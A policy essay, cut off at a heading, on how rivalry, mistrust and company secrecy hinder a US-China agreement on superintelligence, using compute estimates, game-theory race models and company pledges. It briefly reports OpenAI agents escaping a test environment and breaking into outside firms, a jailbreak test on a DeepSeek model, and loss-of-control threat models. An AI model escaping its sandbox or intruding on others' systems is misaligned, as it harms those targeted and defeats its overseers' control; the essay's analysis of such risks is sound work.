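# Rivalry, mistrust and company secrecy as obstacles to international agreement on superintelligence

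## What an agreement on superintelligence would have to do, and who would have to join

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. The strongest models of late 2026 write software and solve hard problems that have clear answers, but their skills are uneven. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that when the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, none could reliably meet the group's standards. The best model did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

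An international agreement on superintelligence would commit states to rules on whether and how anyone may develop it, with some way to check that they comply. No binding agreement of this kind exists. Supporters of one fear a loss of control most. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can set a model's goals by hand or be certain why it acted as it did, so a system much more capable than people might pursue ends that nobody chose. Supporters also fear misuse, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and military advantages large enough to tempt a rival into striking first.

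Others doubt that an agreement is needed, or at least that it is urgent. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, supports international work on AI safety but objects to policy that is based on an outcome whose timing and effects are speculative, and that ignores what advanced AI could do for medicine or climate science. Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposal would forgo useful capabilities and open some routes to authoritarian abuse.

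The word "superintelligence" causes confusion. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing still says "AI". Because the American term covers the whole technology, a U.S.-Chinese "Super Intelligence Dialogue" may deal with hacking tools or faulty chatbots. The name doesn't show that either side has agreed to discuss machines that outthink people.

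### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable models of its time. It needs thousands of specialised processors, or chips, for a frontier model, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Analysts call the computing power that chips supply "compute" and often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

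The developer also gathers data, mostly text and computer code, and its researchers design the model and work out how to train it. During training, the chips run the model over the data again and again, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers improve. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and no engineer writes any of them. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

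A rule that monitored only the largest training runs would miss much of the work that advances AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its users. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

In designing an agreement, it helps to distinguish between things that outsiders can count, things that thieves can copy and things that developers can hide. Outsiders can count chips, because chips are expensive and few factories make them. To some extent, they can also count the data centres that house the chips.

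A model's weights are easy to copy. The newest model from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, has three trillion weights, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is three terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once a company has published such a file, a treaty cannot undo the release.

Research ideas and data recipes are the easiest to hide, and even companies that release their model weights tend to keep them secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with its full data recipe. A developer can also finish a strong model without telling anyone.

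Compute can be counted, but a cap that looks strict when diplomats sign it will limit developers less each year. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of calculation.

### Who would have to join

Five American developers lead in compute. Epoch AI's September 2026 count gave median estimates for December 2025 of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. A foreign government relying on public records would do little better than Epoch AI, a research group that specialises in such estimates.

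OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies (those four and Meta) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An inspector who wanted to see what Anthropic was doing with the chips it rents would have to go to the companies that own them.

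The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. They publish the weights of many of their best models, which the leading American companies mostly do not, and they have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself. The gap is growing, and the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which used the same data. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of those chips are weaker models. Smuggling also makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025.

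Any serious agreement has to start with the US and Chinese governments, because companies cannot sign treaties and only these governments have legal power over the developers on their soil. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition including both could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI or, failing that, by imposing sanctions. No such coalition exists yet, so the forecast is untested, but other countries' dependence on AI infrastructure they don't control is real. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

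A few other states supply something the two powers need. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished parts, which is why Epoch AI could trace them through customs records. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories depend on, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Other states matter as hosts of data centers. Epoch AI lists a planned campus in the United Arab Emirates that would draw five gigawatts, more than twice the power of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

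Very large data centres are hard to conceal, but an agreement that covered only them would leave out most of the world's AI compute. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reported an Epoch AI count of more than 60 giant data centres running or under construction in July 2026, with three of the top 60 in China. The giant centres together accounted for about 27% of deployed AI compute.

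### How far apart the rivals are

China's shortage of compute has not left its developers far behind. For each leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days earlier a closed model on public sale first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

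Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because another month passed. Moonshot had also unveiled the model about twelve days before making it available for download, so the companies were closer than the release date of the weights suggests. However, the lag could also be longer than measured, because Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

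The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart give the scores behind that estimate. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the test, scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for the previous GLM model, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

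Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Brookings, the Washington research institute, says only that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by "several months or more", which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

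A lead of three to ten months is short compared with the time governments take to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact binding only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These estimates support including everyone in an agreement. The short lead is also why neither side wants to move first, because the leader could lose its advantage within months and the side behind can hope to close the gap.

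Open weights add another difficulty, because anyone with the hardware may be able to do within a year what the leading closed models can do today. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A limit on frontier training that did not cover publishing weights would delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability but would not slow its spread.

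### From warning channels to a halt

Proposals for an agreement differ mainly in how much each party must reveal and give up. The least demanding is a warning channel, which lets one government tell another that an AI system has caused an accident or that an attack was not what it seemed. CBS News reported that Washington and Beijing agreed at the September summit to set one up for AI incidents. A channel needs a contact on each side who is willing to answer, but it places no restrictions on anyone and involves nothing to verify.

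Shared testing requires more cooperation. Britain began a series of meetings at Bletchley Park in 2023 that led to a network of government safety institutes, which test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. The Cairo Review says the network made real progress in its first 18 months, but that American policy towards China has put it at risk. Open-weight models are easier to test because their weights are publicly available. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, was therefore able to examine Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it found about level overall with an OpenAI model of December 2025. Testers can examine a closed model before its release only if the developer gives them access.

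Limits on training would cap the computation used to train a model, or require a licence above some level. To enforce these limits, or anything stricter, governments would have to know where the chips are and what they are used for, and promises would be worth little without inspection. Some proposals would go further and pool frontier work in one international project, so that nobody had a rival to race.

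The most far-reaching agreement would be a halt. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would turn that demand into law, with a halt that could last for decades. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon, and they describe stages that lead up to it from where things stand now. A government could stop at any of these stages. An incident channel is useful even if no cap follows, but a halt that leaves out one capable developer would mainly give that developer the lead.

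### What stands in the way

Rivalry is the most obvious obstacle, because each power fears that the other will gain from its restraint. Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present. Mistrust makes this worse, because neither government believes the other's assurances. There is also mistrust within each government, where generals, spies and trade officials want different things from AI. The third obstacle is company secrecy. Developers treat their training data, model designs and safety test results as proprietary, Chatham House notes, and most governments lack the staff, computers and legal authority to get this information themselves. Two leaders could therefore agree in good faith on a limit when neither knew how to check that developers in their own country were following it.

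These obstacles come up in a rough order. Each rival first has to conclude that restraint serves it better than racing, and then get its own militaries, agencies and ministries to agree on one position. Talks can start with communication channels and small agreements, but disputes over copying, spying and chips may wreck these before the rivals discuss anything larger. A firmer deal needs inspection, which states will resist to protect military secrets and companies will resist to protect commercial ones. Negotiators then have to find limits that inspectors can check without learning too much, and settle who gives up an advantage first and what happens to a party that cheats.

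## Convincing each rival that restraint serves it better than racing

A government will restrain its AI developers only if it expects to do better that way than by racing, and that depends on what it thinks its rival will do. Two simple games from game theory describe this kind of choice. In the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all stay together, but if one leaves to catch a hare, those who stayed go hungry. All of them would rather have a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that another will leave first. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept quiet.

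### Two games in one table

The table scores the results for one side, and the other side faces the same scores. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 in the stag hunt, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the stag hunt, where racing alone is worth 3, suppose one side believes the other will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should still race, because racing averages 2.6 and restraint averages 2.4.

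If the prize for racing alone rises to 5, racing averages 3p + 2, which is more than 4p however large p gets. Even a government certain that its rival will keep its word does better by breaking its own. Both sides therefore race and score 2 each, although each would have scored 4 if both had held back.

The remedies differ too. In the stag hunt, reassurance can be enough. If early warning of cheating lets the deceived side restart in time to score 1 instead of 0, the confidence each side needs in the other's restraint falls from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection is not enough unless cheating also brings a penalty of more than one point.

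Much of the dispute over AI policy is about which of these tables matches reality. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its superintelligence and 0 if it doesn't. If the risk of losing control is one in five, winning alone is worth 4 on average. With the other scores unchanged, any higher risk turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Expert opinion falls on both sides of that threshold. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes experts as split between a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and a chance above 90%.

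More elaborate models give a similar result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if that risk is low, but not if it is high. Holding back is harder when they can hide what their systems can do, so company secrecy is an obstacle even before anyone proposes an inspection.

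However, high risk may not be enough to persuade officials. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the table, such an official would score holding back alone far below 0. If that score is −4, the confidence the official needs that the rival will also hold back in the stag hunt rises from 67% to 86%.

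The two governments may also disagree about the values in the table. If Washington would be content with a joint halt but believes that Beijing sees a prize of 5, it expects Beijing to race and so races too. Each government therefore has to convince the other that it wants a joint halt and that it will keep its promises.

### How a race wears down safety

The table treats racing as a single choice, but racers also decide how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that decision in five steps:

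1. Chance gives each of n teams a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum called µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race. When it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
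5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They first assume that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The expected loss is the same tiny amount, now as added risk of disaster, multiplied by the team's 1/n chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of s = µ/(en). Two bitter enemies with µ = 1 would each choose a safety level of one half, which means an even chance of disaster.

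If every team can see every capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is s and the enmity between teams is e, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose before the runner-up finds it worth gambling. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

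In the remaining case each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the fewest precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

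Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows its rival is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ of only 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

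This complicates the design of an agreement, since inspectors would give each side the kind of knowledge that raises the risk in the model. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

Later work softens the result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that with openness, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and take more risks. On balance, public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead nearly settles who wins. Many people who want to race to superintelligence believe that race would be highly decisive.

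The 2013 model also leaves out much that an agreement would change. The teams choose only once, so they cannot reward or punish a rival's earlier behaviour, and they cannot sign an agreement. The model's most favourable assumption is that a careful enough team faces no risk. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, however slowly it is developed, the zero risks in the table are wrong, and two ignorant and cautious teams could still cause a disaster.

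*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from human behaviour to the mathematical models. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in a game are very different from a cabinet or a company board, but the finding is relevant to the next argument, about whether to put a rival further behind.

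### Whether the United States needs a large lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI, partly through tighter chip controls. Its main reason is that an authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models with fewer checks and make governments afraid to regulate, and that useful safety talks with China are most likely when the American lead is large.

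Anthropic offers evidence that Chinese developers need persuading. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors, so its conclusions need more checking than its figures.

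In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also recommended extending the American lead to give the government "more time and leverage". Under its plan, Washington would use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing ways to check compliance with an agreement, without waiting until the lead had grown.

The Armstrong model partly supports this position, since a leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer. But a real leader has to choose to use its lead for safety, and American companies are also competing with one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gaps between them are rarely more than a few months. Even if the United States moved two years ahead of China, Anthropic would still be in a close race with OpenAI and Google, and the commercial pressure to hurry would remain unless the US government restrained all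 of them.

The lagging side's reaction is less clear. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In this model, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, while a very hostile one that is close behind cuts corners to gamble for the advantage. Widening the gap might therefore calm the race, as long as the methods used don't also make the laggard more hostile. Measures to deny China chips could easily widen the gap and increase hostility at the same time.

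A lead can also be too large for rivals to strike a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the leader shares some discoveries with the laggard, which gives up one dangerous kind of technology in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a leader far in front sees little need to share its discoveries, and a rival that has almost caught up sees little need to give up the technology to get them.

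It is also unclear whether the United States could get such a lead. Even the low end of Anthropic's target is longer than most estimates of the present gap. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that Washington can delay China's access to computing power but not prevent it, and that tenfold more compute yields much less than tenfold better performance. Since then, America's share of new compute has grown, but AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail in hacking skills have shortened.

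The dispute is mainly about how long the safety work will take. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, a lead of 12 to 24 months is about long enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has, so Washington probably needs a deal with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Nobody knows how to measure the time required, so a government that is unsure would be rash to rely on the lead alone.

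### Whether racing defeats itself

Other critics of the race think even the winner would regret it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, call this the Manhattan Trap, after the project that built the atomic bomb. They start from a belief held by many supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders believed this too, they would see an American project close to success as a threat to their survival and might attack or sabotage it. If the project survived, its engineers would have to control a system more powerful than any army, using methods developed in a hurry. If they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the armed forces.

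Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. Each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it thinks the other is racing. They add that checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect, because the worse a race would be, the more doubt each side can accept. This holds in the stag hunt, where lowering the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 reduces the confidence a side needs in the other's restraint to 50%.

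The argument is sound if both governments accept its first premise. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and better weapons has less reason to launch a pre-emptive attack, but also less reason to stop racing. The argument is less persuasive to people who, like Amodei, trust their own engineers more than their rival's. He believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Someone with those beliefs still has much to gain from winning the race.

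*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes racers' confidence in their own safety work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) It uses a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, in which developers can handle AI safely only up to a certain level of capability. They need tests that show when they are about to pass that level, and they must stop when the tests show this. Much safety research goes into such tests. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gets little use from them, so a racer loses part of the safety work it was counting on. Competition also pulls researchers and computing power away from the rest of that work.

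Katzke and Futerman's confidence about monitoring has held up less well. They expected a superintelligence project to need huge dedicated facilities that intelligence agencies could tell apart from ordinary AI work. Agencies can find a very large data centre, but the same kinds of chips do research and serve users, and a satellite picture of the building won't show which they are doing. Both sides may still want mutual restraint, but it would be harder to confirm than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

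### Whether the problem is easier than people think

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that the obstacles are as large as everyone says. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are all caught in the race, and all four have called AI a huge danger. They are also rich, powerful and good at getting their way. She asks whether, if they decided together that they wanted to pause, they would really fail to persuade the other people they needed or to work out how to check compliance. She accepts that they would need China's leader, but asks what exactly makes him unreachable.

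Leaders in industry and government were evidently able to talk to each other. By July, Altman was telling reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the American and Chinese presidents met and agreed to set up a warning channel.

Company heads have less control over whether to pause than Grace's essay implies. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Investors also have a great deal at stake. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%, and Anthropic went public in November. Company heads can also lose their positions. Hassabis, whom Grace named in April, was already the "former" head of Google DeepMind when IFP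 published its report.

Grace is more convincing that the problem has had too little effort than that it would be easy to solve. A problem can look impossible when nobody with the power to solve it has seriously tried, and once both presidents wanted the warning channel, they needed only one summit to agree on it. But a pause would require each country to sacrifice something in the race, which the channel did not.

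### What China's leaders seem to want

All of these arguments depend on whether China's leaders are trying to build superintelligence, and the public evidence is thin. Anthropic believes the Communist Party is determined to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, and military strategists who see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles.

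This is good evidence that Beijing wants powerful AI and intends to use it, but weaker evidence that it is racing to superintelligence. Anthropic itself describes the government's AI+ Initiative as a push to get AI into the economy and the state, along with robots and other machines that act in the physical world. A country could do all of that with models a little behind the best.

In April 2025, Brundage and Werner judged that Beijing did not yet see AI as a matter of survival for Party rule. If that changed, they expected it to push for a data centre of five or ten gigawatts, which it could build much faster than the United States could. By that test, China does not appear to be putting everything into one project, because it has few giant data centres. However, it is also short of advanced chips, so it may have few giant sites mainly because it can't build more.

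Chinese companies also tend to publish their best models, and a government that thought it was close to a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let Moonshot put the weights online. Anthropic reported in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from this practice, but Moonshot released the weights of its newest model in November. The evidence so far fits a government that wants to stay near the frontier and use AI widely at least as well as it fits one racing for superintelligence.

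Chinese officials have clearer grounds to suspect the United States. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission that advises the U.S. Congress made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. IFP cites OpenAI and Anthropic leaders who expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If Beijing is not racing now, statements like these could persuade it to start, which would confirm Washington's fears.

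### Rivalry between companies

Companies in the same country face a smaller version of the problem, and the evidence from 2026 is better for companies than for governments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

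The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, explaining that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

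Prominent signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text, and it later reached 1,386 signatures. Support was uneven, though, and Musk's company was conspicuously missing. An early count that Mowshowitz reproduces found 546 signatures from Anthropic, or about 10% of its staff, but only 3% of OpenAI's staff and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

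The statement does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or what China might get in return. Soares complained that it understated the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people who disagree about the risks could all sign. IFP, which also found the request vague, proposed a more precise version. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and chips into safety work or useful products.

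Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories describe something closer to a stag hunt, in which they would slow down if they could be sure that everyone else would. But signing is easy, and a company that saw all its rivals stop might prefer to keep going. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that bind everyone at once, with some way to verify a slowdown. Such rules would help in either game, so the companies' support for them doesn't show which one they are in.

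A harder test of restraint came in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its data. Amodei said the company wanted better security for its weights and more time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

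Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. When the AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, with help from the models they already have, and most of what they learn will still be available in January.

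Anthropic's other new measure may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models. Lifland's group estimates that if this practice continued throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both estimates rely on the same model, their agreement is weak confirmation.

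Some people doubt that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying training. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company made a real sacrifice, which limits how far the delay can reassure a rival. The delay may still have achieved Amodei's stated aims of making the next model safer or harder to steal, and its length does not measure those benefits.

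Amodei hopes that good practice will spread by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its competitors into the race to the top and the race to develop AI faster at the same time, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

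Lifland would go much further. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by an all-out attempt to negotiate. If Beijing refused and kept racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In the terms of the table, Lifland proposes briefly restraining one side in the hope that the other will follow. That could work in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma Beijing would keep racing during the pause. Beijing would also have to respond within months, before Chinese companies caught up.

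## Getting militaries, intelligence agencies and ministries behind one position

Even if the leaders of both countries decide that restraint serves them better than racing, they still need officials from bodies with different interests to carry out the decision. The people who test frontier models mostly work separately from those who use them for war or spying, and still others control exports or talk to foreign governments. Before a delegation can promise anything, these bodies must agree on what it may offer and how much it may reveal.

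Most of these government bodies have something to lose from openness. An intelligence agency that explains its concerns about an AI model may reveal which software flaws it knows about and uses. An army that describes its AI systems helps its enemies prepare for them. A testing centre relies on companies to lend it unreleased models, and the companies may stop if the details could reach a foreign government. Export officials could lose their best means of pressure. Diplomats have the least to lose, but they control nothing that an agreement would limit.

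### Expertise in one place, authority in another

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing, maps these divisions in both countries and finds the same "expertise-authority gap" in each. Power lies with people who know little about testing frontier models rather than with those who know most. The table simplifies the briefing's findings.

| Job | United States | China |
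|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Judging security risks | The National Security Agency and other intelligence and cyber-defence bodies | The security ministries and the army |
| Managing industry and exports | Commerce Department | The state planning commission and the industry and commerce ministries |
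| Clearing models for release | No agency with general authority | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Talking to the other side | Treasury, State Department, White House staff | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it evaluate their models, but only voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

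The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, has far more influence, but the Asia Society doubts that a core intelligence agency belongs in the early rounds of talks with China. The Energy Department also has rare experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's authority to negotiate because the AI talks grew out of trade talks, but his department has a small staff for the job and little experience with AI.

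Unlike the United States, China requires companies offering generative AI to the public to register with a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which requires security assessments. However, the agency mainly polices online information and data, and China has no body designed to evaluate frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes mistake for a Chinese CAISI, is a network of institutes. It does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

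The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the planners, the security ministries or the army. The military has its own groups that watch for commercial breakthroughs and report their assessments to the top leadership. Xi may therefore base his view of AI on advice from people American negotiators never meet. The Asia Society thinks some of this division is deliberate, because Xi has balanced responsibilities among senior leaders instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy.

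For this reason, the briefing warns, a leader's endorsement may produce "a channel, not a process". Officials would have permission to meet, but a process also needs people who can test models, agree on what counts as dangerous and make their own agencies follow through. The Asia Society expects that building a working arrangement from several smaller ones would take at least one to two years, even with goodwill. It also accepts that bureaucracy is only part of the explanation and that rivalry and mistrust remain fundamental.

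### The Geneva talks of May 2024

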